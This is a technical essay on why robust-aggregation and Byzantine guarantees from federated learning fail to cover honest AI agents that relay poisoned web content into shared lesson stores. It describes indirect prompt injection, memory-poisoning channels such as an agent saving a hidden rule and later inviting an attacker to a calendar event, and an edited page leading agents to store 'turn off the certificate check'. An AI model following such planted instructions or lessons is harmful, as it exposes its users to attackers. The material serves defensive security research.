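# Honest agents that relay poisoned inputs, compared with malicious clients in federated learning

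## How a harmful contribution enters a federated model or a shared lesson store

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners keep private. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model without uploading what people type, and hospitals can train a diagnostic model together without pooling patient records. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Because the server has no access to the data, it has little means of checking the changes, and a participant that sends bad ones can damage the model for everyone. Researchers have developed ways of combining changes that provably withstand a minority of bad participants.

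By 2026 developers were linking AI agents in a similar way. An agent here is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading web pages and running commands as it goes. Linked agents share short written lessons, so an agent facing an unfamiliar problem can look up what another agent learned from it. A harmful lesson can enter the pool even when no contributor means any harm. For example, an agent may read a page that an attacker has edited, believe the bad advice and record it as a lesson. It is unclear how far the protections from federated learning cover this case, because most of them depend on the number of bad participants, which may be zero here.

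### One round of federated learning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines federated learning as a setting in which a set of clients jointly train a model by communicating with a server that aggregates their updates. A client is any participant that sends updates, such as a phone or a hospital's computer. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) sets out the round step by step. In round t the server sends the clients the current global model, wₜ, which is a long list of numbers. Client i trains it further on its own data, ends up with a slightly different list, and sends the server the difference, gᵢ. The server then computes

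wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + αₜ · Agg(g₁, …, gₙ)

where the learning rate αₜ sets how far the model moves in one round and Agg is the aggregation rule. In FedAvg, the standard version, Agg is an average. The server sends out the new model and the next round starts. The number of clients varies enormously. *XFED* (2026) distinguishes cross-device systems, which often have millions of clients and use a small subset in each round, from cross-silo systems, where tens to hundreds of clients all take part every time.

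When client updates are averaged, a single client can reverse the direction of learning for a parameter. Suppose 99 of 100 clients send the value 1 and one sends −1000. The average is about −9. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and dropping just one from each end brings the result back to 1. Researchers call rules of this kind robust aggregation. Most of their guarantees require that fewer than half of the participants be corrupted (f/n < 1/2, where f is the number of corrupted participants and n is the total).

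The server cannot simply inspect the updates and discard the odd ones. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) explains that the server has no access to the raw data it would need for checking, and that honest clients' updates differ a good deal anyway because their data differ. A bad update can go unnoticed among these differences, which are usually called heterogeneity.

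### Malicious clients and clients with poisoned data

NIST separates poisoning attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending malicious updates to the server.

A malicious client works for the attacker and may train normally, then alter its update before submitting it. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* also covers clients that an outside attacker has taken over. Proofs usually assume the worst case, a Byzantine participant, which may send anything, including messages chosen to do the most damage.

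A client with poisoned data follows the training procedure exactly, so its update reflects the corrupted data. *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (2023) also attributes this attack to a malicious client, one that feeds tainted samples into its own training. But the client's owner may not know about the poisoning. If someone tampered with a public dataset that forty hospitals downloaded, every hospital would hold some corrupted records among mostly sound ones. The share of corrupted clients would then be 100% if one bad record makes a client corrupted, and zero if only clients that break the rules count.

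### One cycle of a lesson store

A lesson is a piece of text, a rule or a skill (a reusable procedure) that an agent writes from experience for later use. A lesson store is a shared place where many agents read lessons written by others.

GitHub (2026) describes how its Copilot coding agents save and reuse memories. An agent reviewing a proposed code change notices that three files must always carry the same version number. It calls a tool that saves this fact with a reason and citations to the lines of code that support it. When another agent starts work on the same repository (the project's collection of code), the system puts the most recent memories into its prompt, which also asks the agent to look up the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the lines still support the memory, the agent saves it again with a fresh date. If they contradict it, the agent writes a correction. In March,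 GitHub announced that the feature would be on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

Other stores share lessons across repositories. In *cq*, a Mozilla.ai project, an agent queries a commons before it starts unfamiliar work and afterwards proposes what it has learned. For example, it might report that the payment service Stripe returns a success code for some refused requests and puts the error in the response body. Other agents confirm the entry or flag it as stale, and entries confirmed by several agents count for more. The hosted version, *cq exchange*, gives users private spaces where they accept or reject their agents' proposals. Outsiders cannot yet add to the public commons.

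In *SkillClaw* (2026), agents upload records of whole sessions, including tool results, and a central engine, rather than the agents themselves, turns these into skills that it sends back to every agent. So the language model that reads outside content and decides what to keep may sit at the centre as well as at the edge, and in either place its mistakes spread to other agents. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, writes of another such product that once a team shares its agents' context, a wrong fact harms the whole team.

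### Federated learning carried over to text

Two research frameworks from 2026 make the parallel with federated learning explicit. One of them, *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, October 2026), divides an agent into five components: a policy (the model and its prompts), a memory, tools, an evaluator that scores outcomes, and structured knowledge such as rules and skills. Each round consists of a local update, an aggregation and a local adaptation. An upload has one slot per component, and any slot may be empty. Ordinary federated learning is the special case in which only the policy slot is filled and the server adds the weighted average of the parameter changes to the global model.

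*Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, April 2026) describes a framework in which agents and a server exchange text instead of model parameters. Each agent solves its task using the current library of insights, reflects on which techniques it could reuse, and writes a short reasoning trace. The server, a language model, groups the traces, distils recurring fragments into new insights, and sends the updated library back.

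| Step | Federated learning | Yang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server sends | Global model | A view of the shared components, which may differ by client | Library of insights |
| Participant works | Trains on its own data | Performs tasks and distils the logs | Solves a task and reflects on it |
| Participant uploads | Parameter changes | Parameters, text or rules | A reasoning trace in text |
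| Server combines | Average or robust rule | Average for parameters, language model for text | Language model clusters and merges traces |
| Participant uses the result | Starts the next round from the new model | Retrieves the items that match its task | Picks the insights relevant to its task |

The parallel is weakest at the combining step. A trimmed mean is a formula, and one can prove bounds about it. A language model that merges texts has to read them first, so a contribution can steer the process meant to filter it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the coordinator "becomes an agent itself" and that a shared tool description is an instruction to every agent that reads it. They conclude that aggregation must resist malicious contributions, and they call for future work on robust aggregation that tolerates "faulty or adversarial participants". In that wording, as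 in federated learning, the problem lies with the participant.

Merging text does seem to help against ordinary mistakes. Yao and colleagues had a weak model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, produce shared experience for a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to use on 23 everyday agent tasks. The stronger model succeeded on 84% of the tasks working alone, 74% with the weak model's traces simply pooled, and 90% with the merged library. Yao and colleagues think pooling passed errors on directly, whereas merging involved reasoning over many traces at once. However, the errors in this test were the weak model's own mistakes, and no attacker coordinated them.

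### Indirect prompt injection and the honest relay

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent treats them as its own. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker is a third party, and NIST points out that the person harmed is often the system's own user. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) likens the agent to a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that untrusted input induces to misuse its user's authority. Khodayari and colleagues found that such text is already on the web. Among 1.2 billion addresses and two smaller sources, they confirmed about 15,300 instances on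 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Most had little effect, and in controlled tests models complied at most 8% of the time.

An attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that has a memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a user who gives an agent a document and asks a harmless question about it. The agent answers, but it also saves a rule hidden in the document as a user preference. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the agent follows the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list.

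An agent that follows its instructions and writes a harmful lesson because of what it read is an honest relay. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, come closest to a full account of how this happens. Their attacker cannot touch the memory, the system prompt or the user's messages, and controls only outside material such as pages, emails and tool outputs. The agent does the writing, through one of four channels:

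- It obeys an explicit command in the text to remember something.
- It applies a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant.
- It summarises a long session to free up space, and the planted claim survives the summary.
- It turns a task it has just completed into a reusable skill.

Only the first of these needs anything that looks like a command. A false statement presented as useful knowledge can get in through the standing policy, and it has no suspicious wording for a filter to catch. The honest relay is therefore a somewhat wider category than indirect prompt injection. Dash and colleagues do not cover stores that several users share.

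*Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) defines memory poisoning as the deliberate modification of an agent's memory by another, malicious agent, which excludes an honest agent that relays poisoned input. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes a malicious agent that writes false information from an agent that stores malicious outside data as trusted memory, and it gives different remedies for each. An unusual volume of writing may expose the malicious agent, but detecting malicious outside data requires a record of where the content came from.

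### One edited page and 100 agents

Suppose 100 coding agents at one company share a lesson store. Sometimes an install fails because the installer cannot verify the download server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. An attacker edits a popular troubleshooting page to recommend turning off the check. Over a month, 60 of the agents read the page, and 30 of them record the lesson "turn off the certificate check when an install fails". Following this advice lets the install succeed, but it also lets anyone who can intercept the connection substitute their own software. Agents that never saw the page then retrieve the lesson and follow it.

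Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the page alone and runs 10 of the 100 agents. Those 10 can write the lesson in any wording, as often as they like, and vouch for one another's entries. The corrupted share is 10/100, well below one half. Once the company identifies the 10 agents, it can block them and delete what they wrote.

With the edited page, f is 0 if it counts agents that the attacker controls, 30 if it counts agents that wrote the lesson, and 60, more than half, if it counts agents that read the page. If the company shut out the 30, it would lose good contributors, and other agents would go on relaying the page's advice. The attacker has less control than one who runs malicious clients, since each agent may reject the advice or water it down, and the attacker cannot choose which agents come across it.

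The safeguards in the systems above are not equally effective in the two cases. GitHub allows memories to arise only from the actions of people with permission to change the code. That keeps out an attacker who runs agents from outside, but not the 30 relays, which all work for people with permission. Torra and Bras-Amorós propose cryptographic signatures on stored knowledge. A signature shows which agent wrote a lesson and that nobody has altered it since. The 30 harmful lessons would pass this check because the relays did write them and nobody altered them afterward. A provenance label would need to record the troubleshooting page as the source of the lessons.

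Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents may share a source. *cq* gives more weight to what several agents confirm, and Yao and colleagues' server looks for fragments that recur. Ten colluding agents have to coordinate to fake agreement, but the 30 relays agree without coordinating because they all drew on the same page, which is then counted as 30 observations. Yang and colleagues let a client upload a pattern only if enough cases in its own records support it, but an agent meets this threshold by following the page's advice on enough failed installs.

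Their other safeguard works on a different principle. The receiving client tries each incoming item on held-out tasks of its own and keeps it only if the measured gain is at least 2e, where

e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2N) )

for m candidate items, N held-out tasks and a tolerated failure probability η. With probability at least 1 − η, the client then does no worse than it would have done alone, whoever sent the items and for whatever reason. The price is steep. With ten items, 1,000 held-out tasks and η = 0.05, an item must raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points, which few honest lessons would manage. And the promise covers only what the client measures. If the score records whether the install succeeded, switching off the certificate check counts as an improvement.

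That promise does not depend on the sender's honesty. The usual guarantees for robust aggregation do, through f, and in the case of the edited page the value of f depends on who is counting and what they count. So the question for each guarantee is whether it depends on the contributor being dishonest.

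## What federated-learning guarantees promise and whom they count

The idea of a bad participant in robust aggregation comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper on computer reliability. In it, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a system can keep working when a failed component sends conflicting information to different parts of it. They pictured divisions of the Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. Each general observes the enemy and reports to the others by messenger, and the generals combine the reports into one plan, for example by majority vote. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, but traitors "may do anything they wish".

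Lamport and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would lead all loyal generals to the same plan and keep a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. With ordinary messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, because a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from the other lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. If the generals can send unforgeable signed messages, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

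A loyal general can still be wrong about the enemy. Suppose seven generals are all loyal, and the enemy lights hundreds of campfires with nobody around them. Five of the generals report a huge army. Everyone has to use a loyal general's report as he sent it, so the generals agree to retreat. Signatures would not help, since the reports are genuine. The protection against bad plans covers only plans that traitors cause, and this case has no traitors. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice is bad. In effect, this makes the opinion of the loyal majority the standard for a good decision, and later work on machine learning mostly kept that standard.

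### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to training. Its workers, the counterpart of clients, each send the server a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the model. The paper proves that no weighted sum of the gradients withstands even one Byzantine worker. If the server takes a plain average of n gradients, a worker with access to the other gradients can make the result equal any U by sending n·U minus the sum of the others.

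Picking the gradient closest to all the others fails once two workers collude. One sends an extreme gradient that drags the group's centre away, and the other sends a gradient at the new centre. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, therefore ignores distant gradients. With n workers, f of them bad, it scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates at most three bad workers in a group of ten.

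Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards an equal share of the largest and the smallest values and averages the rest. Suppose n machines hold m data points each and a fraction α = f/n of the machines is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems (well-behaved ones with a single best answer), the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

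α/√m + 1/√(nm)

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. Adding machines shrinks only the second term. The harm from a fixed share of bad machines stays.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that the good machines' gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Yin and colleagues' proof assumes that the good machines draw their data from the distribution the model is meant to learn. If most good machines hold records derived from one edited page, their gradients are no longer independent or centred on the true gradient, so neither theorem applies, even though f is zero.

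One solution is to call a client with bad data Byzantine. The mathematics allows this, because a Byzantine client can send anything, including whatever an honest client would compute from poisoned records. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists poisoned data as a cause of Byzantine behaviour, alongside software bugs and malicious players. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) call a worker honest if it correctly follows the server's instructions. A worker with poisoned data does follow the algorithm, but they still include it in f if its whole dataset is open to corruption. They prove separate bounds for workers whose data is only partly corrupted.

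*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) counts corrupted values instead of corrupted workers. Different workers may be wrong about different parameters, and Krum loses its guarantee in this setting. This is closer to a page that misleads different clients about different things. Counting values does not help when one page misleads most of the clients about the same thing.

### The (f, κ) criterion

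Allouah and colleagues also stated the criterion that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call the currently accepted notion of robustness. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, with f below n/2. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f of the vectors,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. If S is the set of honest participants, the output lies close to the honest average, and the permitted squared error is κ times the variance among honest participants. A smaller κ means a stronger guarantee. For the trimmed mean, which here drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f, Allouah and colleagues prove

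κ = (6f / (n − 2f)) · (1 + f / (n − 2f)).

With ten clients and f = 2, this gives about 2.67. No rule can get below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 here.

The limit f < n/2 has a short proof. Suppose five clients send 0, five send 1, and f = 5. If the honest clients sent 0, their variance is zero, so the output must be exactly 0. If the honest clients sent 1, the output must be exactly 1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no aggregation rule can meet both requirements.

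Bareilles and colleagues replaced the many valid values of κ with one number, the worst ratio of squared error to honest variance over all possible inputs. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring gradients, and practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. For ten clients with f = 2, their bounds put the coefficient between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with eight gradients. The constant is now more precise, but error is still measured against the honest average.

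The same is true of what the criterion implies for training. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule ends at a model θ with

‖∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + (a term that shrinks as training goes on),

where L_H is the average loss on the honest clients' data and G² bounds their heterogeneity. Some error remains however long the training lasts, unless the honest clients are all alike. And the whole statement concerns L_H. If the honest clients' data includes the attacker's page, a model that fits the page well has a low L_H.

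### Ten clients and one page

Suppose ten clients send one number each and the correct value is 1. Eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients send 100. The plain average is 20.8. The trimmed mean with f = 2 drops the two lowest values (0.8 and one 0.9) and the two highest (both 100s), and the remaining six average 1.05. The honest average is 1.0 and the honest variance is 0.015, so the trimmed mean's error is 0.05, and the criterion allows an error of √(2.67 × 0.015), or 0.2.

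Now suppose that nobody is malicious, but six of the ten clients have read the same page and send 5. The other four send 1. The server again drops two values from each end, which leaves two 1s and four 5s, with an average of 3.67. The average of all ten honest clients is 3.4. The output is close to the honest average, so the guarantee holds, but the correct value is 1. The criterion with f = 2 covers every group of eight clients, and the average of any such group lies between 3 and 4, so none of them gives the correct value. The guarantee is also much looser, allowing an error of about 3 compared with 0.2 before, because the honest clients disagree so much.

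If we instead count the six readers as corrupted, then f = 6, which is more than half of ten. Dropping six values from each end would leave nothing to average, and by the proof above, no other rule could offer a guarantee either.

The result can differ when there are fewer readers. The table gives the output when two, four or six of the ten clients send 5 and the rest send 1.

| Clients that send 5 | Plain average | Drop two from each end | Drop four from each end |
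|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.67 | 5 |

With four readers, the trimmed mean still works if the server drops four values from each end instead of two. The server therefore has to choose f by the number of clients a bad source might reach, even if it expects no attackers among the clients. With six readers, most clients have read the page, and these rules follow the majority. Heavier trimming then makes the trimmed mean worse, because its output becomes exactly the page's value, which the median and Krum also return. The plain average is closest to the truth, though still far off.

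### Clipping and user-level privacy

Trimming compares the clients' updates with one another. The server can also limit each client's influence, most simply by clipping, which shortens any update longer than some threshold S to length S. With 100 clients in a round and S = 1, one client can move the average by at most 0.01, however extreme its update. Sixty honest clients that push in the same direction can move it by 0.6. Their updates are probably of ordinary length, so the server may have nothing to clip.

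Clipping is also half of the mechanism behind user-level differential privacy, which hides whether any particular person took part in training. In the version that Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, analyse, the server clips each update, adds the updates up, adds random noise in proportion to S, and takes the average. The guarantee compares training runs on two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in the data of one user. For any set E of possible resulting models,

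Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

where M is the training procedure and ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. If one user cannot change the distribution of models by much, one user cannot poison it by much either. For k users, ε grows to kε, and δ grows too.

Xie and colleagues turn this into a certificate for individual predictions. If the model's expected confidence is F_A in its top answer and F_B in the runner-up, the top answer stays the same for any number of adversarial users below

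K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, K is 2.2, so the certificate covers two users. A smaller ε would cover more users, but it needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate and narrows the gap between the two confidences. Xie and colleagues found that a moderate level of privacy certified the most, and that greater heterogeneity reduced how many adversaries the certificate could cover.

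Their adversarial users have full control over their own data and model. However, the proof depends only on how many users' data differs between D and D′, not on who changed it or why. The guarantee therefore also holds for honest clients with poisoned data, as long as k counts all of them. But k can be large. At ε = 0.5, a page that reaches 60 users gives a factor of e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, which is too large to provide a useful limit. Certifying the prediction above against 60 users would require an ε below 0.02, even if the extra noise did not reduce confidence.

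Xie and colleagues also analyse instance-level privacy, where D and D′ differ in one training record instead of one user. That suits small groups of hospitals or companies, but if sixty clients each hold a record derived from the same bad page, sixty records differ. The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as a single difference, so in principle D and D′ could differ in everything that came from one source. To enforce this, the server would have to limit each source's total influence, but an ordinary model update doesn't record which sources shaped it.

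### Certificates stated in clients

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) certifies predictions made by majority vote. The server assigns each client to one of N groups by hashing its user ID, trains a separate model for each group, and classifies a new input by a majority vote of the N models. A client belongs to only one group and cannot change its ID after registering, so a malicious client can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up. If 351 of 500 models vote for one label and 149 for another, 100 malicious clients could bring the count to 251 against 249, and the prediction would not change.

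Cao and colleagues define a prediction's certified security level as the largest number of malicious clients that cannot change it. This number is about half the gap between the top two labels, and no larger number can be proved without assumptions about how the groups train their models. With 1,000 clients divided into 500 groups, 81% of test images of handwritten digits had a correct label that no attack by 100 malicious clients could change. An earlier version of the idea, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), samples the groups at random and also states its guarantee as a number of malicious clients.

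They chose to count clients because certificates for ordinary, centralised training count poisoned examples, and a single malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. An edited page may instead put one bad example in each of many clients. As with privacy, the proof does not depend on motive, so one could count every client that has read the page. But even if all 500 models agree, the certificate covers at most 250 of the 1,000 clients, so it gives no guarantee if the page reaches more than that. Random groups do no better, because if 60 of 100 clients have read the page and the server forms groups of ten, only about one in 20,000 possible groups has no reader.

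A model may still predict correctly without a certificate, because the proof assumes that any group with a bad client votes for the wrong label. An honest client with one bad record among thousands may hardly affect its group's model. Cao and colleagues discuss an earlier defence, CRFL, which certifies a model against one particular attack if the change to the malicious clients' training data is small. They object that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes. That objection is strong in their setting but much weaker for an honest client that has read one bad page. However, CRFL's certificate does not automatically apply to honest clients, since the attack it covers also involves malicious clients enlarging their updates.

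### Detecting and excluding clients

Some defences try to find the bad clients and remove them. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a server that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client as malicious if the real updates differ from the predictions in several rounds. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), the server compresses the updates into a few features, in which malicious ones should stand out. It sets its threshold only after all the updates have arrived, so that attackers cannot learn it in advance. Removing malicious updates is meant to eliminate their effect entirely. This claim rests on experiments, and Cao and colleagues point out that such methods have no provable guarantee.

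Neither method would be likely to notice an honest client with a poisoned page in its data. If the page was there from the start, the client's updates are consistent with its history. A client that meets the page halfway through training may look inconsistent for a while, but so would one whose owner had taken up a new hobby. When most clients have read the page, a threshold based on all the updates is more likely to flag the clients that have not.

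*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) is unusual in treating honest clients with bad data as a separate category. It uses the history of a client's gradients to distinguish malicious clients from "unreliable" ones, which are benign but hold some low-quality data that can make their updates look malicious. It mentions earlier work that drops clients whose updates fail to improve the model over several rounds. That may be sensible for a phone with blurry photos, since dropping the phone also removes its poor data.

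Blocking a client leaves the edited page in place. In the earlier example of 100 coding agents, 60 read the page in a month and 30 recorded its advice. Suppose the company blocks those 30, and each month 60% of the remaining agents read the page and half of those readers record its advice. The company would block 21 more agents in the second month and about 15 in the third. By then it would have lost about two-thirds of its agents, none of them malicious. Correcting the page or blocking access to it would not have required removing any agents.

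### Attesting the client's software

Remote attestation checks the client's program instead of its updates. A protected chip in the device signs a fingerprint of the running software, and the server accepts updates only from devices whose fingerprint matches an approved version. An attacker who has rewritten the training code then cannot take part, as long as the chip is secure and the approved program has no exploitable flaw. Fake clients simulated on one powerful computer, which Cao and colleagues mention as a cheap way to add clients, would also fail the check.

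In Farhadkhani and colleagues' terms, perfect attestation would make every client honest. It would rule out Byzantine failure but not data poisoning, because the fingerprint covers the program but not what it reads. All 30 agents that recorded the bad lesson would pass, since they were running exactly the software the company had approved.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tool execution and coordination between agents, and includes a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. In Chu's example, a web document corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, and nothing looks abnormal at either point.

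### Byzantine models for groups of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply the Byzantine model to language-model agents, which give wrong answers even when nobody is attacking them. Two recent papers differ on whether a well-behaved agent that gives a wrong answer counts as Byzantine.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides Byzantine agents into adversarial agents, which ignore the protocol, and faulty agents, which follow it but give incorrect answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. The paper calls every agent that is not adversarial "honest", so a faulty agent is honest but still counts as Byzantine. Agents that are neither faulty nor adversarial are called "reliable". The paper limits the number of Byzantine agents around each reliable agent, rather than in the whole group, to at most F neighbours.

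In this method, each agent answers a question and sends the answer to its neighbours. Each agent then scores the answers it receives, drops up to F that scored lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The network has to be connected well enough that dropping F messages per agent does not split it into isolated groups.

Lee and colleagues tested this with seven agents: four strong models, two weak ones that counted as faulty, and one adversary, so F = 3. They compared it with an older method that relies on agents' self-reported confidence, and the adversary always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% under the older method and only from 83% to 82% under the new one. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. On 100 mathematics problems in the same network, the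 two weak agents improved from 26% to 34%. Excluding them as faulty would have lost that improvement.

An honest relay fits this model fairly well because it follows the protocol but passes on unreliable information. Its error does come from outside, whereas Lee and colleagues list internal causes. The problem is again the number of affected agents. Their method needs a network that is (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. If 100 agents are split into two halves, no agent has more than 50 neighbours outside its half, so F can be at most 49, even if the network is fully connected. If 60 of the 100 have read the edited page, F would have to be 60.

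The scoring step also has a weakness in this case. Each agent judges its neighbours' answers with its own model, which prevents an adversary from inflating its score, but an agent that has read the page may well give high scores to answers that agree with the page. Lee and colleagues prove that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high, in that agent's own judgment, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If that judgment comes from the page, the proof still holds but is of little use. They also assume that every question has a definite correct answer, which a lesson such as "turn off the certificate check" does not have.

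Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, counts an agent as honest if it follows the protocol. Byzantine agents may do anything, including inserting advertisements into their answers or colluding on scores. Jo accepts that honest agents sometimes give poor answers, but assumes these answers are no more anomalous than a known probability distribution would predict. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria, such as factual contradiction. The system combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors. Both the workers and the evaluators need an honest majority.

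This works for ordinary hallucinations, where different agents tend to make different errors and a majority can outvote the occasional bad answer. An agent that has read an attacker's page is honest by Jo's definition, because it follows the protocol. But it breaks the assumption about honest errors, because the attacker chooses the error and can cause it in many agents at once. Classing such agents as honest makes the guarantee rest on a false assumption, while classing them as Byzantine leaves no honest majority if 60 of 100 workers have read the page. The evaluators cannot correct for this if they have read the same page, since the geometric median of their scores will follow whatever most of them believe.

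## Proofs about honest participants with poisoned data

A client that follows the training procedure on corrupted data is the closest counterpart in distributed learning to an honest relay. Some proofs about such clients concern an attacker who corrupts all the data of a few clients. Others concern an attacker who corrupts a little of every client's data, which is closer to the case of many agents that all read the same web.

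### All the data of a few clients

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for a large class of learning problems, a defence built only for poisoned data can reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor compared with a defence against Byzantine clients. They had asked whether protection against Byzantine clients is excessive when the realistic threat is poisoned data, since clients with poisoned data have less freedom than Byzantine ones.

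They measure error as Q(θ) − Q*, where Q(θ) is the average loss of model θ on the honest clients' data and Q* is the lowest value that this loss can take. Suppose f of the n clients hold wholly poisoned data. In the worst case, every training algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind is left with an error of at least the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ).

Here ζ² bounds heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The number μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. If μ is small, a model can have a gradient close to zero and a loss still well above the minimum.

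The matching upper bound uses a trimmed mean at the server, and each client sends a running average of its recent gradients to reduce noise. The remaining error is of the same order even if the f clients are Byzantine, as long as n exceeds 2f by a fixed proportion.

The lower bound comes from two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose ten clients hold one number each, eight of them 0 and two of them 2, and the server must estimate the average over the clients whose data isn't poisoned. In the first situation, the attacker has poisoned the two clients with 2s, so the right answer is 0. In the second, those two clients have unusual but unpoisoned data, and the attacker has poisoned two of the others by giving them 0s, so the right answer is the average of six 0s and two 2s, which is 0.5. The server receives the same ten numbers both times, so any answer it gives is wrong by at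 least 0.25 in one of the two situations.

Heterogeneity among honest clients protects the attacker. As honest clients are allowed to differ more, the two unusual clients can be further from the rest, and the gap between the two possible answers widens.

Poisoned clients also slow training. The number of rounds needed to average out random noise is proportional to (1 + f)/n, where f of the n clients are poisoned. With 100 clients, going from no poisoned clients to ten multiplies this part of the training time by eleven.

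These results allow poisoned data to be as extreme as the attacker likes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied a milder case, in which clients follow the procedure but some of their training examples carry the wrong label, such as spam marked as genuine mail. Wrong labels can push a client's gradient only so far. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, let ξ be the largest such distance for an honest client, and let δ be the share of poisoned clients. Leaving out constants, the errors that remain after long training are:

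- δ²A² for the plain average
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean
- δ² · min(A², ξ²) at best, for any algorithm that does not know which clients are poisoned

When honest clients' data differ greatly, A and ξ are about the same size, and no method can beat the plain average by more than a constant factor. At δ = 0.4, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times larger than the plain average's. If 60 of 100 clients are poisoned, the trimmed mean has no guarantee, but the plain average still has one, of order 0.36A², though an error that large may be far too large to be useful. The earlier example with ten clients is a case of this, since the plain average came closest to the truth once six of them had read the page. The result also depends on A being limited. Peng and colleagues prove that it is for a standard type of classifier, but nothing similar limits how wrong a written lesson can be.

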